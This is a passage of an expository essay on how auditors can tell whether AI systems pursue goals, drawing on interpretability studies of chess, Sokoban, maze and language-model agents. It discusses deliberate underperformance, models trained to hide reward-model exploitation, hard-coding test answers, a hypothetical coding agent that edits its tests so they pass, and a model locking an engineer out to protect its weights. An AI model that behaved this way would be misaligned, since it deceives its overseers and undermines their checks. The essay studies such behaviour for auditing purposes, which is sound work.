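A low score is at least as hard to interpret. The model may have no goal, or a competing one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. They compare this to how people and animals weigh any task against saving energy. An auditor could test this by adding a command that returns the average of sixteen readings at once. If the model then built towers as tall as its ability allowed, it had probably been falling short because it avoided the extra steps.

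The researchers may also have misjudged the model's ability, because a model could be good at every subtask and still not see how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The score can also be too high, which is less obvious. A program that takes exactly one reading of each block, whatever the task, looks bad at measuring when tested alone. The estimate of the best it can do in the tower task is therefore low, and the program scores 1 by reaching it. The measure detects a drop in effort between small tasks and large ones, but not carelessness that is the same in both. A model that deliberately underperforms can raise its score by holding back in the small tasks or lower it by holding back in the large ones.

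The method also works only for tasks that divide into parts whose results predict the result of the whole. Stacking blocks divides this way, but running a server for a month probably doesn't. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model's score on suitable tasks is also some evidence of how it behaves in others. The stable ranking of the models supports this, but all the tasks involve blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of fields.

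### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A low score doesn't show what a model's failures have in common. A competent system with a different goal should keep missing in the same direction, whereas a system without a stable goal might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They split a model's errors into two parts:

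Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The paper's main measure is variance divided by error. At 0 the model always makes the same mistake, and near 1 almost all of its error comes from inconsistency. The paper first called this share "incoherence", then renamed it "error-incoherence" after criticism.

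For example, a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and 27 of the versions pass a test. The error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so variance's share of the error is 0.9. For a single pass-or-fail test, this share always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always fails the same half of the tests has a share of 0, while a model that fails each test half the time has a share of 0.5, though both fail equally often.

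Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all current in summer 2025. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a broader range of subjects), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about matters such as being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question or task. For every model and every kind of task, errors were more inconsistent where the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

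Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore also compares longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent, so the pattern is not just a result of harder questions taking longer. The inconsistency could still come partly from the questions, because for some of them a short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several.

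Among the Qwen3 models, the larger models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced inconsistency more reliably than increasing model size did. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. A model that acts on a server can't average its actions this way, because it usually can't undo them.

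The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Six others ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent generally ranked lower on the second list. With so few raters, this is mainly evidence of how people use these words.

### Is a consistent mistake a sign of another goal?

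A pocket calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time, but that doesn't mean its goal is to give wrong answers. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the online critic RobertM makes this objection using the example of a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. All its errors are systematic, so it is perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, agreed about the broken model. A faulty test that rejects a model's correct code would also produce a consistent error that isn't the model's.

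Hägele and colleagues' most controlled experiment has the same difficulty. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But the smaller networks strayed from the path and got stuck. RobertM argues that their bias came from a lack of ability and isn't evidence that they were aiming somewhere else. That seems right, since Hägele and colleagues trained every network to copy steps towards the same point.

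They do divide bias further, into how far the model departs on average from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. The first part could still come from a rival goal the model learned, a skill it failed to learn, or both, so the division doesn't answer the auditor's question.

Inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal either. If a model locks the engineer out by a different method each day, its commands vary but the result is always the same.

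Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own goal would show up as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome they don't want. Errors that are mostly variance would then be reassuring, since any bad behaviour would be less likely to push consistently toward one outcome. This inference is reasonable for tasks that such a goal would affect. But a goal of protecting its weights gives a model no obvious reason to get chemistry questions wrong, so those mistakes are poor evidence about that goal. The questions about shutdown are more relevant. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one of them on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable. They also acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

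To tell a defect from a goal, the auditor has to find a case where the two would cause different mistakes. If the model keeps failing to restore an engineer's access, the auditor can ask it to restore a colleague's access with the same command. If it fails again, it probably can't do the job. If it succeeds, inability is a poor explanation, and the auditor can offer it a different command for restoring the engineer's access. A model that wants the engineer locked out should avoid that command too, but if the failure came from a bad habit tied to the first command, it should disappear.

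## What a system's internals can show

An auditor with white-box access can read and change the model's activations, so she doesn't have to wait for the model to make a revealing mistake. Two systems that issue the same commands may compute them differently, so evidence from the activations could distinguish an agent from a device even when both descriptions fit the behaviour.

Researchers who look for goals inside networks report three kinds of finding, and each requires them to specify something different in advance.

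| Finding | What the researcher has to specify | How a system without goals could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Future actions can be decoded | Only the actions | It follows a stored sequence |
| The outcome aimed at can be decoded | A candidate goal, or a variable that could be one | It registers the outcome but doesn't act to bring it about |
| Altering the represented outcome redirects behaviour | A candidate goal and a way to rewrite it | It reacts in a fixed way to whatever it senses |

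Being able to decode a system's future actions from its internals is weak evidence by itself that the system is goal-directed. The pins on a music box's cylinder encode the rest of the tune, so anyone who knows the mechanism can read the notes before they sound. But the box isn't goal-directed, because it would play the same notes regardless of their effects.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

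A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network on thousands of examples, label each set of activations with the correct answer, fit the probe, and test it on new examples. A linear probe has one list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and picks the answer for which w_k · g is highest, where g is the list of activations. A nonlinear probe can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it finds more information, but it also does more of the computation itself.

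The activations of a maze-solving network encode the picture of the maze, so a powerful probe could solve the maze itself and output a route that the network never computed. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the probe small. They can also check for it by training the same probe on the raw picture, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does as well on either, its success on the original network isn't evidence that the network computed the route.

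Networks can also carry information that they don't use. A model that reads a server log may represent the day of the week even if none of its commands depends on it. Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether the output depends on it. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. They also need a comparison edit of similar size, because a rough enough change to any part of a network can disrupt its output.

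### A chess network that looks ahead

The earlier comparison of AlphaGo's parts left open whether a policy network can learn to plan without a search program around it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a closely related one, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches, but they used only the network, which processes each position once. It processes the board's 64 squares much as a language model processes the tokens of a text, so they could study the activations for one square at a time.

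Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the chess network Leela solved but a smaller version of it didn't, because easy positions may not require looking ahead. In one of the remaining puzzles, white sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela represents the rook's move when it chooses the sacrifice.

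For each puzzle, the researchers found a small edit to the position, such as an added piece, that changed Leela's move but barely affected the smaller network. They then copied activations from the edited position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they did the same with the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the edited square and the first move's destination because both obviously matter. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

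They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million of the same type, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

The experiment relied on knowing that Leela plays to win. The puzzle collection lists the best line of play for both sides, where "best" means best for winning. Jenner and colleagues dropped the puzzles that Leela failed because Leela might have been looking ahead along some other line, and this would have been hard to show without knowing which one. An auditor who doesn't know a system's goal would have the same difficulty with every puzzle.

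The experiments also covered only unusually hard positions and followed a single line of play, so they didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) later studied the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

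Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An auditor could therefore describe a system's planning correctly and still predict the wrong action.

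### Plans in Sokoban

An auditor doesn't need to know the best line of play if they use the system's own later behaviour as the correct answer. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so thinking ahead helps. The network learned from reward and has no built-in model of the game. It performs three rounds of internal computation before every step.

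Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on a network's internals to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the network will next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it will next push a box off it, if at all. The correct answers come from the network's later moves, so the method doesn't require knowing what the moves are for. Even probes with only 160 parameters did far better than probes that received the raw board.

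The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it wait for five steps, it had 15 extra rounds of computation, and its decoded plans matched its later behaviour more closely as those rounds went on.

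They then tried to change the network's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the longer route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along that route. For comparison, they instead added the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The intervention succeeded if the network took the longer route and still solved the level.

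| Layer edited | Network's own route: trained probe | Network's own route: random probe | Route of a box: trained probe | Route of a box: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between random probes. Without them for comparison, a reader might take a 56% success rate as stronger evidence than it is.

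An auditor could therefore detect much of a network's planning without knowing what the plan is for. She could use only the network's actions to establish that it forms plans and that they influence what it does. Evaluation is harder to establish, because she has to know that boxes belong on targets before she can say that the network replaced a bad plan with a better one. She could observe the growing match between plans and later behaviour without knowing this, but the match would also grow if the network settled on its moves gradually for some other reason.

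The same experiment suggests a way to look for an unknown goal. When the researchers changed the network's route, it usually still got every box onto a target. An auditor who didn't know the rules could change the route in many levels and see what the final positions have in common. A stored sequence of moves would be unlikely to end with every box on a target after such a change. Bush and colleagues built their levels so that both routes led to a solution, so the method would need testing on ordinary levels. The auditor would also still have to record the right features of the final positions.

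### A maze network with movable cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change a network's goal rather than its route to that goal. The network had learned to reach cheese that was always within the top right 5 × 5 squares of its training mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

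Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time, so the network's choice wasn't random. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. An auditor who assumed a single fixed goal would have treated many of the network's moves as mistakes.

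Researchers studying a maze-solving network found that eleven of 128 grids of activations about halfway through it seemed to track the cheese. They replaced the activations in these eleven grids with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred action changed at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The eleven grids therefore affect the action mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

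Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. But it didn't go to some edited locations, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese, and it was easier to redirect to squares near its usual path to the corner. Editing all eleven grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better than either. The network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

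The edit may have changed the network's goal or where it represents the cheese as being. The second reading fits better, because the edit has roughly the same effect as moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the activations associated with cheese often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing any. The clockwork mouse with a magnet in its nose would pass a similar test, since anyone could redirect it by holding another magnet to its nose. But the toy can't find its way around walls to the new location. The maze network's detours are therefore better evidence of a goal than its changes of direction.

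In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that a door is open or wanting it to be open. These two attitudes have the same content, so a probe that decodes "the door is open" doesn't by itself establish which attitude the system has, if it has either. To tell them apart, we have to find out what the representation does. Changing a belief about the door should change the route the system takes, while changing a desire about it should change which results count as success. By that standard, Mini and colleagues mostly edited a belief.

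### A language model in a grid

These networks each played one game, and the researchers studying them already knew what training had rewarded. Arghal and colleagues applied Chalmers's approach to a general language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map of a grid between 7 and 15 squares wide, with one token for each square, and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning before each move.

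Arghal and colleagues also tested how the model used keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This is a small version of the tests in which psychologists break the link between an action and its reward. The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the model collected the key mainly to open the door. The remaining 17% looks more like a habit, and they suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In a grid with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the useless key 67.3% of the time.

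The researchers trained probes on the model's activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probes classified each square as the model's own position, the goal, a wall, an open space or padding. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly overall, and 75.7% on grids eleven squares wide, where a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The decoded maps rarely missed the goal, but they often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal too, and they reproduced the walls poorly. Even in the largest grids, the best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from its true position.

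Since the prompt contained the whole grid, the activations were bound to contain some information about it. The large gap between the two probes might mean that the model stores the map in a complicated form, or that the nonlinear probe did part of the reconstruction. Either way, the map alone doesn't establish that the model is pursuing the goal.

### Did the model act on its own map?

Arghal and colleagues therefore compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. If a decoded map places the goal one square too far left, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that inaccurate maps, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the model's failures.

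The argument is sound in principle, and a purely behavioural score can't make this distinction. But the share is hard to judge without knowing how many of the same moves would also be optimal on a randomly distorted map. In an open grid, when the goal lies diagonally from the model, two of the four moves are optimal, so a wrong move will often be optimal on even a badly wrong map. The share also fell from 88.4% in grids with few obstacles to 37.4% in the most maze-like ones, where far fewer moves are correct by chance.

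The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged across grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. If the decoded map faithfully copied what the model acts on, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues point out that they had reduced each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. That may reflect the model's uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

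They also decoded the model's next ten moves. Their decoder had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. A two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned and 66.49% of the time from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases using the activations from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

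A decoder can easily beat random guessing, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. Varying the decoder's size was a more useful control. If the decoder had been solving the grid itself, larger decoders should have done better throughout, but the four-layer decoder was often worse than the two-layer one.

After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. The next move became easier to decode, but sequences of five or more moves became harder. The model may have been replacing general information about the grid with information about what to do next. An auditor who looked only at the activations just before an action might therefore miss a longer plan that was detectable earlier.

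### When patching does nothing

Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the decoded information. They made pairs of small grids in which the position of either the goal or the model differed and no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one grid to the other, one layer at a time, trying three layers and several positions in the text. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

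Copying the activations in all layers at once did change the model's move. In control pairs whose two members had the same correct move, the patch left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so it wasn't just disrupting the model.

Arghal and colleagues infer that the information behind the move is spread over many layers. That is plausible, but copying every layer doesn't isolate a represented goal. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is much like giving it the other grid to read, and replacing everything at the last token before the answer may simply copy the other run's decision. The study found information about future moves and the goal's location inside the model, but it didn't redirect the model by changing the goal alone. Arghal and colleagues describe establishing a causal link as an open challenge.

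Anthropic's researchers had already come closer to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), though for a much smaller kind of goal. They studied how a Claude model writes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented words that could end it. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or inserted another, the model often wrote a different line that led naturally to the new ending.

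This case is closer to editing a goal than the cheese experiment was, because the word at the end of the line hadn't been written yet, so the representation couldn't be a perception of it. The model also had to choose different words to lead up to it. But the researchers could look for the planned word because they knew that couplets rhyme. A goal that a model can reach within one line of verse is also very different from the goal of protecting its weights for a month.

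### What a capable agent must have learned

Probes test whether a system has a particular representation, while some theorems show that a sufficiently capable system must contain information about its surroundings, whatever its design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved one such theorem in *General agents contain world models*, for systems that take a goal as input, as a language model takes an instruction. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

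They consider goals with up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garage". For every such goal, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition happens half the time, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals must have learned its probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible meets the same bound with 101-step goals.

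The proof extracts these probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. We could ask the agent to bring about either "the door opens on at most r of 100 attempts" or "it opens on more than r", and watch which one it pursues. If its choice switches at about r = 70 as we raise r, the door opens roughly 70% of the time. We don't have to look at the agent's activations or ask it about the door. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities well even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

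The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the agent sees everything, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. It doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

An earlier theorem concerns changes to the environment instead of new goals. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that makes nearly optimal decisions after a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases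 and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof mixes different changes in varying proportions and finds the point at which the best decision switches, much as the door example does.

This theorem assumes that the system is told what has changed, that its utility function is known, and that its decisions don't affect the environment. The last assumption holds when a system makes a diagnosis but not when it runs a command on a server. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proof.

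Both theorems assume that a system competently pursues a known goal, so an auditor can't use them to find out whether a system has a goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives the policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and their own method derives the environment from the policy and the goal. An auditor who knows only the policy and the environment still faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

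### A table that contains a world model

A system can also "contain" a world model in this sense without using it to plan. Suppose someone who knows the environment works out the best action for every goal and every history, and stores the answers in a table. The table satisfies the theorem's conditions. Because the method for extracting the world model uses only the policy, it would extract the same model from the table as from a planning system with the same policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses one to plan.

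Behaviour alone can't rule out a lookup table unless the table would be too large to build, as Block's was. With 20 states, there are about ten trillion ordered lists of ten states to visit, allowing repeats. A network with a few million parameters can't store a separate answer for each list, so if it handles them all, it must be using some regularity.

That regularity needn't be planning. A table with only 400 entries could give the best action in each of the 20 states for each of the 20 destinations. A program that used it to reach one destination after another would handle all ten trillion lists without predicting or comparing outcomes, though it would need something more for choices between incompatible goals, like those in the proof. The argument from size therefore rules out the crudest tables, but an auditor still has to look inside a system to find out whether it evaluates outcomes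 as it runs.

### How far internal evidence breaks the tie

Behaviour shows a planner's response to only one utility function, so it can't separate Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. Changing the goal represented inside the system can show how the planner responds to other utility functions. If the system then competently pursues the new goal, it doesn't look like an indifferent planner, which would act the same way whatever its goal.

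An agent description gains support each time it correctly predicts the response to an edit of the system's activations, as in Orseau and colleagues' comparison. The Sokoban results are the best example, because the researchers chose a route before each edit and the network usually took it. This isn't proof, because someone could still describe the system as a device and treat the edited activations as one more input, just as they could treat many environments as one. But that description has to cover edits that never occurred in training, and it gives no reason to expect the response to each one.

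Internal evidence doesn't resolve every ambiguity that behaviour leaves. The pairs with reversed signs remain possible, though they matter little to an auditor asking only whether the system has a goal. The auditor also has to decide what a representation stands for, and labelled examples settle this only for the situations they cover. In the maze network's training, the labels "cheese" and "top right" would have been nearly interchangeable.

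In a footnote, Richens and colleagues warn that researchers risk circular reasoning when they try to show that a system has a world model by editing that model and checking that behaviour adapts. A system that adapts well to such edits must already have a causal world model, so researchers who expect it to adapt have assumed what they want to show. A successful edit is still evidence, because it could have failed. The warning does affect how we interpret failed edits, since a system may represent a goal and still respond badly when someone changes that goal in a way the system never encountered in training.

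Positive findings therefore deserve more weight than negative ones. If a simple probe can decode a system's plans, and changing those plans redirects its behaviour, that is strong evidence of planning in Sokoban and good evidence in hard chess positions. A failed search for goals, such as Rajcic and Søgaard's attempt to probe raw weights, is much weaker evidence that a system has none. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal in most grids, so it clearly used the goal's position, yet changing that position in a single layer had no effect in any of the 456 runs. If the auditor edits one layer of the model on the server and the model keeps removing the engineer's access, she can't conclude that it isn't protecting its weights.

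## Auditing deployed language-model systems

The networks in the Sokoban and maze experiments were complete systems, so the researchers knew what they were testing. A deployed language model is usually one part of a product, so an auditor could test the model (the weights), the character it presents to users, the model with its scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns), or a group of copies that work together. One of these may be goal-directed even if another isn't.

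### Model, character, product or group

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism, a predictive account of beliefs and desires like Dennett's. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the task is then to find a unit whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that the model as a whole isn't such a unit. No single set of desires predicts all its behaviour, since the same model can comfort one user, play an insulting pirate for another and, given different instructions, refuse to discuss anything but train times.

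Many philosophers prefer to attribute goals to the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever computers it runs on. Within one conversation, an auditor may be able to predict ChatGPT's replies very well by assuming that it wants to fix the user's spreadsheet. The auditor could therefore conclude that the virtual instance has goals but the model does not.

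Another view is that a language model plays roles. In an early version of this view, the model can simulate a huge range of characters, and any goals belong to those characters. Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer version, in which later training and the system prompt shape one lasting character, a helpful assistant, and the model by default predicts what that character would do. They cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it behave like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. In this version, a goal could recur across conversations because the model keeps playing the same character.

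A model can do damage by pursuing the goal of a character it is playing. The essay *janus simulators* argues that a pure simulator poses little danger, but that one that successfully simulates an agent poses more, since the agent may have dangerous goals. For example, if a model removes an engineer's access because a threatened AI in a story would do so, the engineer is locked out even though the goal came from the role. To find out whether the goal belongs to the character, the auditor can give the same weights a different character and repeat the task.

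The auditor also needs to know how long a goal could last. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes on a great deal of internal information. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate streams from the 100 tokens before it. Between conversations, only the weights and whatever the scaffold has saved remain. If the model returns to a project from the day before, the auditor can delete the scaffold's notes and check whether the model still returns to it.

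Companies mostly use "agent" for the product. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasises a model's control over its own processes and tools. The paper counts goal-directed behaviour as only one of five dimensions on which such systems can differ.

### A coding agent that edits its own tests

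Suppose a company asks its coding agent to repair a function that calculates delivery dates. Automated tests compare the function's output with the correct dates. Five times in two weeks, the agent replaces a correct date in a test with the function's wrong output, and the tests pass. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, so the case is realistic.

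There are at least four explanations. The agent may be reproducing a pattern from its training data, where programmers often update a test after changing a function. It may have misread the instruction as a request to make the tests match the function. It may be pursuing a passing score regardless of what the company wants. Or it may be pursuing that score as a means to another goal, such as getting its code into the live system.

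| Explanations to separate | What the auditor changes | What the first predicts | What the second predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or misread instruction | She writes that the tests are correct and must not change | Often keeps editing | Stops and repairs the function |
| Habit or passing score | A locked copy of the tests decides the score, and the agent can see that edits don't help | Keeps editing | Stops and looks for another way to pass |
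| Habit or further goal | The same locked copy | Keeps editing | Stops, if the goal depends on the score |
| Misread instruction or passing score | She forbids edits that would still raise the score | Stops and repairs the function | Keeps editing, or finds another way to pass without a repair |
| Misread instruction or further goal | The same ban | Stops and repairs the function | Keeps editing, if passing still serves the goal |
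| Passing score or further goal | The agent learns that the company will delete the code whether or not it passes | Keeps editing | Stops, if the goal depends on the code being used |

Only the copied habit involves no goal, since an agent that misread its instruction is still pursuing the task as it understood it. The first three rows therefore concern whether the agent has a goal, and the last three concern which one. The auditor can't rely on the locked copy alone to establish that there is a goal, because an agent that believes the company wants the tests changed would also keep editing. She would mistake that agent for a device unless she also clarified the instruction.

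The test in the first row is the least reliable. In training text, a ban on editing the tests is usually followed by work that leaves them alone, so a system that edits tests out of habit might also stop. The auditor could convey the same fact less directly, such as by putting a signed contract with the correct dates in the project folder. An agent that had thought the tests were out of date would then have a reason to repair the function.

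The last test resembles Kenton and colleagues' check on whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. The auditor doesn't need to name the further goal, as long as that goal depends on what happens to the code. But the agent has to believe the code will be deleted.

More than one explanation may be true. If the agent edits the tests in 36 of 40 runs with the original instruction and in 6 of 40 after a clear ban on editing them, misreading the instruction probably explains most of the edits, but the remaining six need another explanation. The auditor should report the rate of edits under each condition.

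The auditor also needs to find out which part of the system, or combination of parts, the explanation applies to. Suppose the scaffold keeps returning failed tests to the model until everything passes, and the model suggests editing a test only on its fourth attempt. The product keeps trying to get the tests to pass, but the model would have stopped after one attempt without the scaffold. If the scaffold has saved a note that changing the expected dates solved the problem last time, deleting the note may be enough to stop the edits. And if one copy of the model edits the test while another approves the change, the auditor could miss the pattern by testing each copy separately.

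### Searching for planted objectives

Auditors rarely learn whether their explanation of a deployed system was right, so researchers have planted objectives in models and asked others to find them. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases they had left out of the demonstrations, which is better evidence of an objective than repetition of the trained examples would be.

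Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, points out that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. An outside auditor of a commercial model will usually lack it too.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the auditing exercise into a repeatable benchmark. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations and others from 40,000 documents describing it. Further training made the versions less likely to admit to their hidden behaviour.

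Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version by questioning it, sometimes with extra tools, and then submitting ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool, which used an auxiliary model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest versions, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

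Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some versions, but the investigator did best with tools that only varied the prompts. One hidden behaviour was similar to the coding agent's. When a programming problem was impossible, the model hard-coded answers to the test cases and presented the result as a full solution. One tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigators did not identify the behaviour because they asked general questions about puzzles and code.

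An investigator can succeed on AuditBench without establishing that the model has a goal. The planted behaviours include inventing citations and becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on, and a model could do either without pursuing any outcome. Even the model that hard-codes test cases could have copied the habit from its training conversations, and the guess "It hard-codes test cases" would count as correct whether or not the model had a goal.

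### Models with nothing planted

A search for planted objectives must also include models without any, to show how often auditors find a goal that isn't there. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour. The investigator must end with ten guesses, so it could name one real behaviour and nine imaginary ones and still succeed. It would also produce ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour.

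Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced false leads. One tool altered the models' activations to make them more honest, but the altered models often reported misalignment they didn't have. Another tool, Petri, has an automated auditor hold many conversations with a model. Investigators that read its summaries often went on to test for self-preservation, while those with ordinary chat almost never suggested it. Some guesses counted as wrong may have been right, though, because the researchers hadn't removed the quirks Llama already had.

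An audit's false-positive rate matters most when hidden goals are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployed models have one, and an audit detects three quarters of them, or about 38. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 950 models, nearly four in five of its findings are correct, but if it wrongly flags 20%, only about one in six findings is correct.

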